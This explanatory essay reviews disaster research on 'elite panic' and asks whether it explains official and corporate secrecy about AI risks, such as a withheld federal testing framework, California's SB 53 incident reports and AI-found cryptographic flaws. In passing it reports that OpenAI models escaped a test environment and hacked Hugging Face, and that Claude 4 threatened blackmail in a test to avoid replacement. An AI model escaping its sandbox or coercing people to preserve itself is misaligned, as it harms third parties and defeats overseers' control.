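# Elite panic: what disaster research says about official secrecy, and how it applies to AI risks and incidents

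## What disaster researchers found about panic and officials

In the sociology of disasters, "elite panic" means leaders' fearful distrust of the public in a crisis, and the withholding of information or use of force that results. "Elite" covers anyone whose position gives them power over organisations, resources or information, such as a mayor or the head of a company that runs a nuclear plant. Writers usually credit the phrase to Caron Chess and Lee Clarke of Rutgers University. The idea builds on an older finding that people caught in disasters seldom panic, although the officials responsible for them often expect it. Whether elite panic can explain secrecy about the risks of artificial intelligence depends partly on how solid that finding is and exactly what it covers.

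The research began in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when American government agencies wanted to know whether the population would panic after a nuclear attack and paid social scientists to study how people behaved in disasters. By the 1960s, according to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), those researchers had concluded that panic was not a problem in disasters, that local residents did much of the search and rescue, and that misconduct tended to be less common than usual.

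### What counts as panic

Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, starts from the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of panic as excessive fear that leads to "extravagant or injudicious efforts" to reach safety. This definition requires both fear out of proportion to the danger and reckless or harmful action because of it, so neither terror alone nor sensible flight counts. The crowds who ran from the falling towers of the World Trade Center in September 2001 were not panicking by this definition, although they looked panic-stricken on television, because their fear was proportionate to the danger and running was the right thing to do.

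Witnesses use the word "panic" more loosely than researchers do. A construction worker who had been on the 34th floor of the North Tower spoke of "a mass panic" in the stairwell. Clarke thinks that survivors who talk this way are mostly reporting how frightened they felt. Officials and journalists also use the word loosely. Tierney and colleagues cite its use for the surge of people looking for information during the 2001 anthrax attacks, and for the "evacuation shadow", in which people outside the official danger zone leave because they are cautious or do not fully understand or trust the warning. Researchers first documented the shadow after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Both responses make work for emergency planners, but neither is reckless.

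Clarke's claim is about people in physical danger, and he treats moral panics separately. A moral panic is a public overreaction to a supposed threat to shared values, often encouraged by officials or the media. Clarke accepts that these happen and gives scares about witches, drugs and sex as examples.

### The evidence that people rarely panic

The oldest evidence in Clarke's article comes from the Second World War. Researchers for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which began work in 1944, studied German and Japanese cities after firestorms and nuclear attack. They recorded a great deal of terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

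The fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, in May 1977 is a harder test, because it resembles the proverbial fire in a crowded theatre. It killed 165 people. About 1,200 were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits, one of which led back towards the fire. When staff told the customers to leave, most filed calmly towards the two side exits, and all the deaths occurred near those exits. Once smoke and flames entered the room, some people screamed, pushed, or jumped over tables and chairs. Norris Johnson, the sociologist who investigated the fire, found that few people acted in panic. Nobody beat a way through the queue or dragged weaker people aside. Clarke blames the layout of the building, and adds that more people would have lived if the crowd had felt the urgency sooner.

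He makes a similar argument about the World Trade Center. Almost everyone below the floors that the aircraft struck survived, in large part, he argues, because they walked down in good order. Passengers on American Airlines Flight 1420, which crashed and caught fire at Little Rock in 1999, gave federal investigators more than thirty pages of testimony. Most of those asked about panic said there had been none. One man who said that "panic set in" also described how he and several others pulled at a hole in the fuselage to widen it, and how he then let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out ahead of him.

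Clarke's explanation is that people keep following the rules of ordinary life in a disaster. They are with friends, relatives and colleagues when it happens, and they look after whoever is next to them.

Clarke picked these cases to make a point, and he concedes that football stampedes and real instances of uncontrolled flight occur. He also concedes that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare. Instead he offers the judgement of E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center (now at the University of Delaware). Quarantelli wrote to him that in nearly 700 field studies he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. This judgement draws on long experience and an enormous body of observation, but it is still a recollection. In the same letter, Quarantelli said that he no longer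 thought "panic" should be a concept in social science at all.

*Myths About Disasters*, a later textbook chapter by Williams, Kemp and colleagues (2024), including the crowd psychologist John Drury, is more careful than its title suggests. It treats such beliefs as statistical generalisations, not absolute errors. The claim that people rarely panic seems well supported, but the claim that they never panic does not.

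### Clarke and Chess on elites and panic

If the public seldom panics, officials' expectation that it will needs explaining. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) observed that writers attribute panic almost exclusively to the general public, and asked how people in power relate to it. They proposed three relationships: elites fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. They fairly described their argument as "evocative, not definitive". The paper is conceptual. It illustrates these relationships with many examples, including their own research on the anthrax attacks, but does not measure how often officials or the public panic.

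The Three Mile Island accident is a clear example of elites fearing panic. According to Clarke, representatives of the utility hid how serious the accident was from the public and even from government officials. They did so, in words Clarke quotes, to "ease the level of panic and concern". The evidence for this motive is the utility's own explanation, and a company in that position had other reasons to want calm. Clarke also describes false reassurance by the US Army, which told people living near its chemical weapons sites that nothing could escape. After releases of mustard gas and sarin, the Army said that there had been no danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and Clarke worries that they may not believe a true warning either.

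Examples of elites causing panic are harder to find, because people who flee usually have good reason to. At a football ground in Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and 130 people died. The police caused the flight, but Clarke refuses to call it panic because that would shift the blame to the victims. Quarantelli thought that one of the main conditions for panic was a shared expectation that a particular kind of crisis leads to panic. If he was right, officials who keep warning people about panic may make it a little more likely.

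The popular phrase "elite panic" got its sting from cases where elites themselves panic, and New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is the usual example. People often confuse this with elites fearing that the public will panic, but either can happen without the other. A civil servant may calmly write "the public will panic" into an emergency plan out of habit, and withhold a warning years later without feeling any fear. A mayor may panic over something unrelated to how the public will take the news. An explanation of secrecy mostly depends on leaders believing that the public will panic, whether or not they are frightened themselves.

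### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, causing 22 cases of the disease and five deaths (Center for Health Security, 2022). Clarke (2002) took Washington's reluctance to inform the public fully as a sign that leaders thought people were prone to irrational panic.

Clarke's own fieldwork with Chess gives a more complicated picture. According to START's *Effective Organizational Communication During Crises*, a project description from a research consortium on terrorism, preliminary interviews with health officials had suggested that local responses to the 2001 anthrax attacks differed, so the researchers compared four places in New Jersey with different experiences of the crisis. In *Facilitation of Risk Communication During the Anthrax Attacks of 2001*, Chess and Clarke (2007) reported that where professionals in hospitals, public health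 departments and emergency management already trusted one another, agencies communicated better among themselves and so with the public. This mattered even in towns with no contamination, which still had to deal with scares over white powder. Conflict among agencies hindered this communication. Chess and Clarke also warned that centralised control, the usual remedy for confused messages, can suppress the improvisation that a crisis demands.

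*Miscommunication during the Anthrax Attacks*, a companion study by O'Neill, Calia and colleagues including Chess and Clarke, traced how false reports of anthrax infections in one New Jersey town reached the media, and found organisational failures behind it. Chess and Clarke, whose names are associated with "elite panic", therefore explained much of the bad communication they studied by how agencies worked together, without attributing it to frightened or contemptuous officials.

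Officials were also learning as they went. According to *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, the investigation was complex enough to challenge even experienced epidemiologists, and new information kept arriving. Workers in a mail sorting room may not be able to tell whether officials are hiding a danger or don't yet know about it.

In November 2001, after doctors diagnosed inhalational anthrax in a Connecticut woman, health officials recommended preventive antibiotics for workers at the mail facility that served her area. The first tests of the building were negative, but later tests found spores. Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002), in *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, sent questionnaires to 100 randomly chosen workers. Ninety-four had obtained the antibiotics, 68 of those had started taking them, and 21 of the 68 had stopped. Workers who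 never started or who stopped said they did not believe they had been exposed, or cited side effects or the early negative results. This looks more like what happens when reassurance comes first and the correction later than like panic. In New Jersey, more workers took the full course, which *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* attributes partly to frequent communication among postal workers, hospital staff and health officials.

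### Katrina and the spread of the phrase

Kathleen Tierney, a disaster sociologist then at the University of Colorado, gave elite panic its most detailed description. Rebecca Solnit quotes her list of five elements in the book *A Paradise Built in Hell*:

- fear of social disorder
- fear of the poor, minorities and immigrants
- obsession with looting and property crime
- willingness to use deadly force
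- action on the basis of rumour

Tierney's elements of elite panic do not include secrecy. They describe leaders who send in troops, and a leader who withholds bad news would fit few of them. But in *Metaphors Matter*, Tierney and colleagues write that worry about public panic can lead officials to delay warnings and keep back information that people need.

Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005, is her main case. She and her co-authors read two weeks of coverage in three newspapers. Reporters described the flooded city first in the language of riots and then of war, and they passed on stories of murder and child rape in the Superdome stadium that later proved groundless. The governor of Louisiana at first put search and rescue ahead of everything else, but within three days of the storm she and the mayor had ordered public safety officers to go after lawbreakers instead.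 The governor announced that National Guard troops back from Iraq had their rifles "locked and loaded". Soldiers searched hundreds of evacuees at the convention centre for weapons and drugs before letting them wait for buses out.

The switch from rescue to policing is the strongest evidence for elite panic in this literature, because leaders acted on rumour and people who needed rescue bore the risk. Tierney and colleagues say the order affected stranded people's chances of survival, though they don't estimate by how much. They also acknowledge that there was no solid data on how much looting took place, and they accept that mass looting can happen. It did on the Caribbean island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, where Quarantelli attributed it to near-total destruction, a government that had stopped functioning, and old resentments of class and race. They write that conditions in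 New Orleans were in many ways similar. The leaders were wrong about the Superdome, but it was reasonable to prepare for some disorder.

Solnit, an essayist and historian, brought the term to a general audience. In The Rumpus' *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), an interview about her book, she credited Chess and Clarke with the term and described it as the way elites "freak out in crises" while the public generally does not. Her example was the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, when soldiers shot people as looters, killing as many as 500 by one estimate she cited. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who said the term was new to him, brought another interview passage to computer security readers in his blog post *Elite Panic* (2013). In it, Solnit says that elites tend to believe in a selfish and "essentially monstrous" human nature, and that she sometimes suspects it is their own. This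 goes well beyond anything Clarke and Chess set out to show. Her later essay *Chrome Plated Pistols and Pink Polos* stretches the term further, to armed homeowners and vigilantes.

*Scrap the Myth of Panic*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, most clearly explains the meaning of elite panic that matters for secrecy. It describes elite panic as a fearful distrust of the public that prompts leaders to restrict information.

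### How well the finding stands up

Researchers may find panic rare partly because they define it so narrowly. Zebrowski (2013), in *The nature of resilience*, points out that Quarantelli had redefined panic as actual or attempted physical flight, which is easier to observe than mass hysteria and much narrower. Quarantelli then added that flight seems appropriate to the person fleeing, given the little that person can see. Together, these two steps leave hardly any panic that could be called irrational. Clarke's definition has a similar weakness, because only an observer who knows the outcome can judge whether the fear was excessive.

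A more modest version of the finding holds up. At the exits of the Supper Club, people mostly did not fight one another, though they could have, and that is true however panic is defined. The definitions cannot support a claim about how frightened people were or how well they reasoned. The evidence also comes largely from sudden physical dangers such as fires, floods and earthquakes. A bank run is a different kind of problem, because each person's sensible withdrawal harms the rest.

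The narrow definition of panic also casts doubt on the term "elite panic". If limited information excuses a crowd that flees, it is unclear why it should not also excuse a mayor who hears from every side that armed gangs hold his city. A better criticism is that the mayor commanded the rescuers, so he had a stronger duty to check the reports before he moved them. "Panic" may be the wrong word for this kind of bad judgement by someone in power.

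Zebrowski's own objection is to the story in which scientists discovered that populations are naturally resilient and governments then adjusted their plans. He does not argue that people panic. In his view, the "resilient population" is a product of neoliberal government, which prefers to shape the conditions in which people look after themselves. The timing gives him some support, because the American research was decades old before British emergency planners reorganised around it at the turn of the century, so evidence alone evidently did not persuade them. But explaining why officials came to accept an idea does not show whether it is true, and Zebrowski offers no counter-evidence on how crowds behave.

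Researchers can ask officials whether they believe in mass panic. *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) reported a British survey of 448 people: 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners and coastguards, 120 football stewards, 78 students and 89 other members of the public. Respondents rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (agree strongly). These are the average scores on some of the topics.

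| Belief | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Crowds are subject to "contagion" | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
| Authorities are immune to panic | 4.65 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.25 | 4.56 |
| Information should be restricted | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
| Experts alone should run the response | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.70 |

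The professionals were neutral on the statement that crowds panic, but they agreed with most of its component ideas. The public believed in mass panic more firmly than the police did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the powerful distrust crowds. Every group also opposed restricting information, the police most strongly.

One result does favour the elite panic account. Across the whole sample, people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict information, and the belief accounted for 19% of the variation in that willingness. Two earlier surveys also found belief in panic among people working or training in emergency management. Local emergency managers in one midwestern American state endorsed the panic myth, and Italian trainees in emergency management all agreed that panic was a natural reaction to disaster.

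None of these respondents was a minister or a chief executive. Drury and colleagues recruited many of the professionals through sympathetic contacts, and they measured support for restricting information with only two questions, which were weakly related. They also note that a questionnaire cannot show whether people act on such beliefs in an emergency, or use them afterwards to shift blame from managers to the crowd.

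Tierney had already suggested a motive other than fear. In *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003), she argued that the image of a fragile public suits organisations that want a larger role in managing crises. An agency that says "people would panic" might believe it or might just find it useful, and the public couldn't tell which from the statement alone.

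## The argument that secrecy about AI rests on a false fear of panic

The argument applies the panic research to AI in four steps. The leaders of AI labs (the companies that develop the most advanced AI models) and the officials who deal with them learn of a danger before anyone else. They expect the public to overreact, so they delay or soften the news. People then lose time to prepare, and once they find out, they trust the next announcement less.

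In some ways the argument is stronger for AI than for a flood. People who live beside a river can see the water rising, but nobody outside a lab can watch how an unreleased model behaves, so the public depends on what the lab or the government chooses to tell it. Experience is also unlikely to correct leaders who wrongly expect panic. As The Scholar's Stage points out, panic is so rare that leaders can easily take credit for preventing it. An official who hides a danger and then sees a calm public will probably conclude that the secrecy worked.

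Writers who apply "elite panic" to AI more often mean leaders' alarm about what the public will do with the technology than secrecy about its risks. Applying the term to that secrecy is mostly an inference from disaster research, not a published claim.

### What would have to be true

Clarke and Chess described how elites fear panic, cause it and panic themselves, but they did not offer a test for deciding when secrecy is a case of it. The concept implies one with three parts:

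1. **Withholding:** leaders withheld or softened information about a danger.
2. **Motive:** they did so because they expected the public to overreact.
3. **Error:** that expectation was wrong.

These conditions are an inference from the concept of elite panic, not an established standard. Motive is usually the hardest to show, and error depends on it, because an expectation of panic can be mistaken only if someone held it. A company that hides a danger to protect its share price may be behaving worse than one that hides it for fear of panic, but research on crowds doesn't apply to the first company's decision.

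Covid-19 shows what good evidence of motive looks like, because officials said in their own words that they wanted to avoid panic. Tanner Greer, who writes The Scholar's Stage, collected much of this evidence in *The Myth of Panic* (Palladium, 2021). Donald Trump knew that the virus was more dangerous than flu, but told the journalist Bob Woodward that he was not raising the alarm because "I don't want to create panic". Chinese officials told a World Health Organization team that they needed help "communicating this to the public, without causing panic".

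Other items in Greer's collection are weaker evidence. A nurse in Wuhan wrote that staff still could not wear protective clothing because it might stir up panic, even after hospital managers had made endless calls to the authorities. The nurse was reporting someone else's reason. China's National Health Commission also forbade laboratories to publish data on the virus's genetic sequence without permission. Greer attributes the order to similar concerns but quotes no reason from it.

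Officials who feared unrest in 2020 were mistaken, but they had some historical grounds for the fear. Greer observes that when cities in China, Europe and the United States locked down, there was plenty of fear but no looting or revolt. He admits that epidemics are a harder case than most disasters, because strangers may carry the disease, and that disaster sociologists lack the data to settle the question. He instead cites the historian Samuel Cohn, who surveyed hundreds of epidemics over 2,000 years. Cohn found that before the nineteenth century only the Black Death set off violence or persecution, and only in Germany and the Low Countries. From the nineteenth century on, civil disorder did accompany plague, cholera and smallpox.

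*The 'Stomp Reflex'* (Kemp 2021), a BBC Future essay about governments that reach for emergency powers in a crisis, draws on the same research. Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, links to both Clarke's 2002 article and Clarke and Chess's paper, and uses the term "elite panic". He writes about troops, surveillance and censorship during the pandemic, not secrecy about AI. But he identifies a harm missing from the four-step argument: governments that suppress information also stop receiving it. In Taiwan, by contrast, a health official spotted a popular post about the virus on a discussion board, and the government acted early. However, Kemp calls the stomp reflex a power grab, and a government can grab power without believing that the public will panic.

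### What AI leaders say in private

The closest parallel on AI to Trump's remark to Woodward is a pair of Axios columns about what AI leaders say off the record, though the columns are less direct.

In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost all the AI leaders its journalists asked in private said their worst fear was a killer pathogen that someone creates with AI's help. The leaders also say this publicly, according to Axios, but "in more careful ways", so they are at most withholding a matter of tone. A month earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed an open letter warning of bioweapons derived from AI. Axios doesn't compare the private and public statements, so readers can't judge how much they differ, and it suggests no motive for the difference. People are blunter in private about most things, and chief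 executives have lawyers and investors to think about. The report therefore doesn't show that the leaders are more careful in public because they fear panic, or that they are mistaken to be.

The column from May 2025 comes closer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. It also reported his view that companies and government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and quoted him as saying that AI's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Other AI executives had told the journalists privately that they shared his concern. If that is accurate, they softened their public message, which meets the withholding condition, although they held back a forecast rather than a known fact.

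Axios wrote that the US government said little because it was worried about losing ground to China "or spooking workers with preemptive warnings". This is the clearest statement of an elite panic motive in any of these AI cases, but it is the journalists' own interpretation. They name no official who held this view, and they give competition with China as an alternative motive in the same sentence.

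Amodei expected people to dismiss the job losses he predicted, which is nearly the opposite of fearing panic. "It sounds crazy, and people just don't believe it," he said. The government did not give a blunter warning, so it is unknown whether one would have made workers overreact. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by the following May he was changing his message on jobs. He may have started sugar-coating too, or he may have changed his mind, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

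### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to advanced AI models up to 30 days before release to test them. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only the participating companies would learn the details. These companies did not get a copy of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House presented the final version at a meeting in early August and did not let anyone scan or photograph it.

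The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, including the seven-page framework.

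The government undisputedly withheld information in this case. It cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. It did not cite fear of public panic, though there is some reason to doubt that its stated reasons were the real ones. In August, The Next Web reported that the government had classified its cyber benchmarks and the threshold that determines which models the framework covers, but not the framework itself. An official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That sounds more like a habit of secrecy than fear of the public. There is no sign that officials expected people to overreact, so this case doesn't support the argument that secrecy rests on a false fear of panic.

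The framework also fits the argument badly because it is a procedure rather than news of a danger, such as test results. In June 2026 Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing unit. Citing unnamed sources, the Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the executive order. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office addressed the same reports. If the reports are accurate, the government withheld the kind of information that people could use to prepare, but nothing in them suggests that it did so to keep the public calm.

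### Incident reports in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, requires companies to report accidents to the state but not to the public, and it keeps their reports out of public view. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

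The reporting section, available in full on the legal database CounselStack, exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists have no right to see them. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A reader might learn that several serious incidents had happened without learning whose models were involved.

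The withholding condition is met, at least for the state's copies of the reports, though a company remains free to publish its own account. The stated reason for withholding them is unusually easy to look up, because California's constitution requires legislators to justify any limit on public access. They wrote that publishing the reports could endanger public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". They did not mention public overreaction, and although an official worried about panic could cite "public safety", so could one worried about helping hackers. The motive is therefore unproven, so the question of whether a fear of panic was mistaken again does not arise.

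SB 53's narrow definition of an incident probably keeps more from the public than the exemption does. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the legal researchers at LawAI concluded that state laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to disclose the breach. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap in the definition is poor evidence that anyone feared the public would panic. OpenAI had earlier opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but that August it asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its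 AI safety laws*).

### Who argues for openness

Most people who campaign for openness about AI do not mention panic, and their arguments do not depend on whether leaders fear it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups sent to President Trump, accepts that he may have legitimate reasons to keep some parts of the framework secret. The signatories want its standards and structure published so that Congress can legislate with full knowledge and the largest labs do not gain an advantage over smaller ones that have never seen the rules. They also warn that secrecy will erode public trust. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) adds that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because Congress faced a deadline on a related law and new models were already going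 through the review.

After the Hugging Face breach, people inside the industry called for openness. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted "radical transparency" from OpenAI, as ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that the whole industry needed to prepare for more such attacks. Catasta saw the details of the breach as practically useful for defence.

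Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the broadest case against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it, and he predicted that leaders would keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and he thinks they would most likely get it wrong. If they got it right, that small group would hold unprecedented power.

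He used to believe that openness would make things worse by speeding up a race between developers. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that foreign governments would find out anyway. He notes that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was still hidden from Congress. He now wants labs to publish the capabilities of their internal models and their arguments for why those models are safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, but not to release the models themselves. He concedes that openness would help some bad actors learn things sooner, and says he is not confident about the details.

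Kokotajlo also predicts that leaders will keep secrets because they fear "public backlash and general chaos", competitors racing harder and, privately, being shut down. Fear of chaos fits the elite panic account, but fear of backlash may not. If a lab were secretly building something that could escape its control, a public demand that it stop would be a proportionate response to a real danger. Leaders who kept quiet to avoid that demand would be protecting their project from people whose judgement might be sound. Kokotajlo's account is a forecast, so it isn't evidence of why anyone has kept a secret so far.

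### The labs' reply

AI labs can answer that they show little fear of frightening the public. Their leaders sign open letters about bioweapons. Amodei predicted mass unemployment in the same month that Anthropic revealed the "extreme blackmail behavior" of its new model, Claude 4, in a test. The model had threatened to expose an engineer's affair after emails suggested that the engineer was about to replace it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

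This is a good reply to the charge that labs hide danger in general because they think the public can't cope, but a weaker one when the charge concerns a particular piece of information. A company can talk freely about catastrophe in the abstract while keeping quiet about a recent accident. Critics also told Amodei that his warnings were hype for his own product. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. OpenAI's report came out in late August, a month after Delangue and others had publicly asked for the details. Anthropic deserves more credit for disclosing the blackmail test, which outsiders might never have heard about otherwise.

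## Two competing accounts: security needs and alarmed leaders

A lab's leaders may speak freely about catastrophe but keep one discovery secret because they fear that hackers or hostile governments, rather than the general public, will learn of it. If so, research on how crowds behave has little relevance to their decision.

### When the feared reader is an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that does harm itself or helps someone else do harm. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Bostrom also pointed out that a general idea can be dangerous without any technical detail, and that drawing attention to something can be dangerous even if people already know it. If a government revealed only that a particular encryption method had a weakness,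 attackers would still learn where to look.

The finding that people rarely panic doesn't answer this argument, because it describes what most people do in an emergency, while one capable reader may be enough to cause harm with hazardous information. Someone can accept everything Clarke wrote about the Supper Club fire and still consistently want to keep a security flaw secret.

However, "information hazard" is a broad term. Bostrom's catalogue also includes the distress that true information can cause, the embarrassment of having it known, and a firm's loss when competitors obtain its intellectual property. Leaders who feared panic, or feared their shareholders, could therefore correctly call a document an information hazard. The panic research is irrelevant only when the expected harm comes through an attacker.

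### The encryption findings

The clearest AI case so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government networks, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. They said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

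Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They defended the testing by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

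The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, added that Google had paused too. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and demand a first look at significant findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. In their joint statement, the companies were less supportive of restrictions. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research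 would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award winner at MIT, accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people who find a flaw in a deployed system should disclose it carefully, particularly when others need time to assess and fix it, but she objects to slowing the search for flaws. The NSA's reported request conflates the two. People trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

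Her distinction limits how much secrecy an information hazard can justify. Keeping a known flaw quiet while defenders replace the system makes sense even if rivals will eventually find it, because defenders can use the extra time. But stopping the search is justified only if rivals are unlikely to make the same discoveries on their own. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up more than half the lead.

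The NSA's counterargument is that American labs' research could help rivals. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal it. A lab that has stopped looking for weaknesses has fewer findings to steal. The strength of this argument depends on how well the labs guard their findings, and outsiders have little information about that.

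### Whether fear of panic played a part

Journalists did describe the episode in terms of panic. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, wrote that the government and the industry had to work out how to warn the public "without fueling panic or helping adversaries", and VandeHei used a similar phrase. Among officials, the closest to this was an unnamed US official's remark to Caputo and colleagues: "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending."

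That official had clearly imagined people hoarding food, but the remark doesn't explain why officials had kept quiet earlier. It came after a week of rumours and a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, and the official was trying to correct the rumours. VandeHei reports that the administration and the labs had been talking privately since the summer, and that the NSA then issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected. The agencies also told people to move to the new standards, which an organisation can do without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, so the advice was useful to the public but gave attackers little. Officials who mainly feared panic would have had more reason to hold back the warning itself.

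The silence still had drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complained that the agency in charge of civilian cryptography standards had published only one statement, with no technical detail. As he understood it, the experts who knew more were "sworn to secrecy". Speculation filled the gap, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

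Clarke and Chess describe three relationships between elites and panic: elites fear it, cause it, or panic themselves. This case is closest to elites causing it, though "panic" may be too strong, since selling bitcoin is hardly reckless after the government announces that some unnamed cryptography is weak. Faisal relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking, according to two people familiar with them. Official confirmation would have calmed many people, but it would also have narrowed an attacker's search.

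### Why Anthropic published the attack on HAWK

Anthropic had treated an earlier discovery differently. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Anthropic announced the result on 28 July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

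Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication put no users at risk, and its designers could drop it immediately. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at this work, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). The December weaknesses, by contrast, are in systems people already use. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 just to move their own systems.

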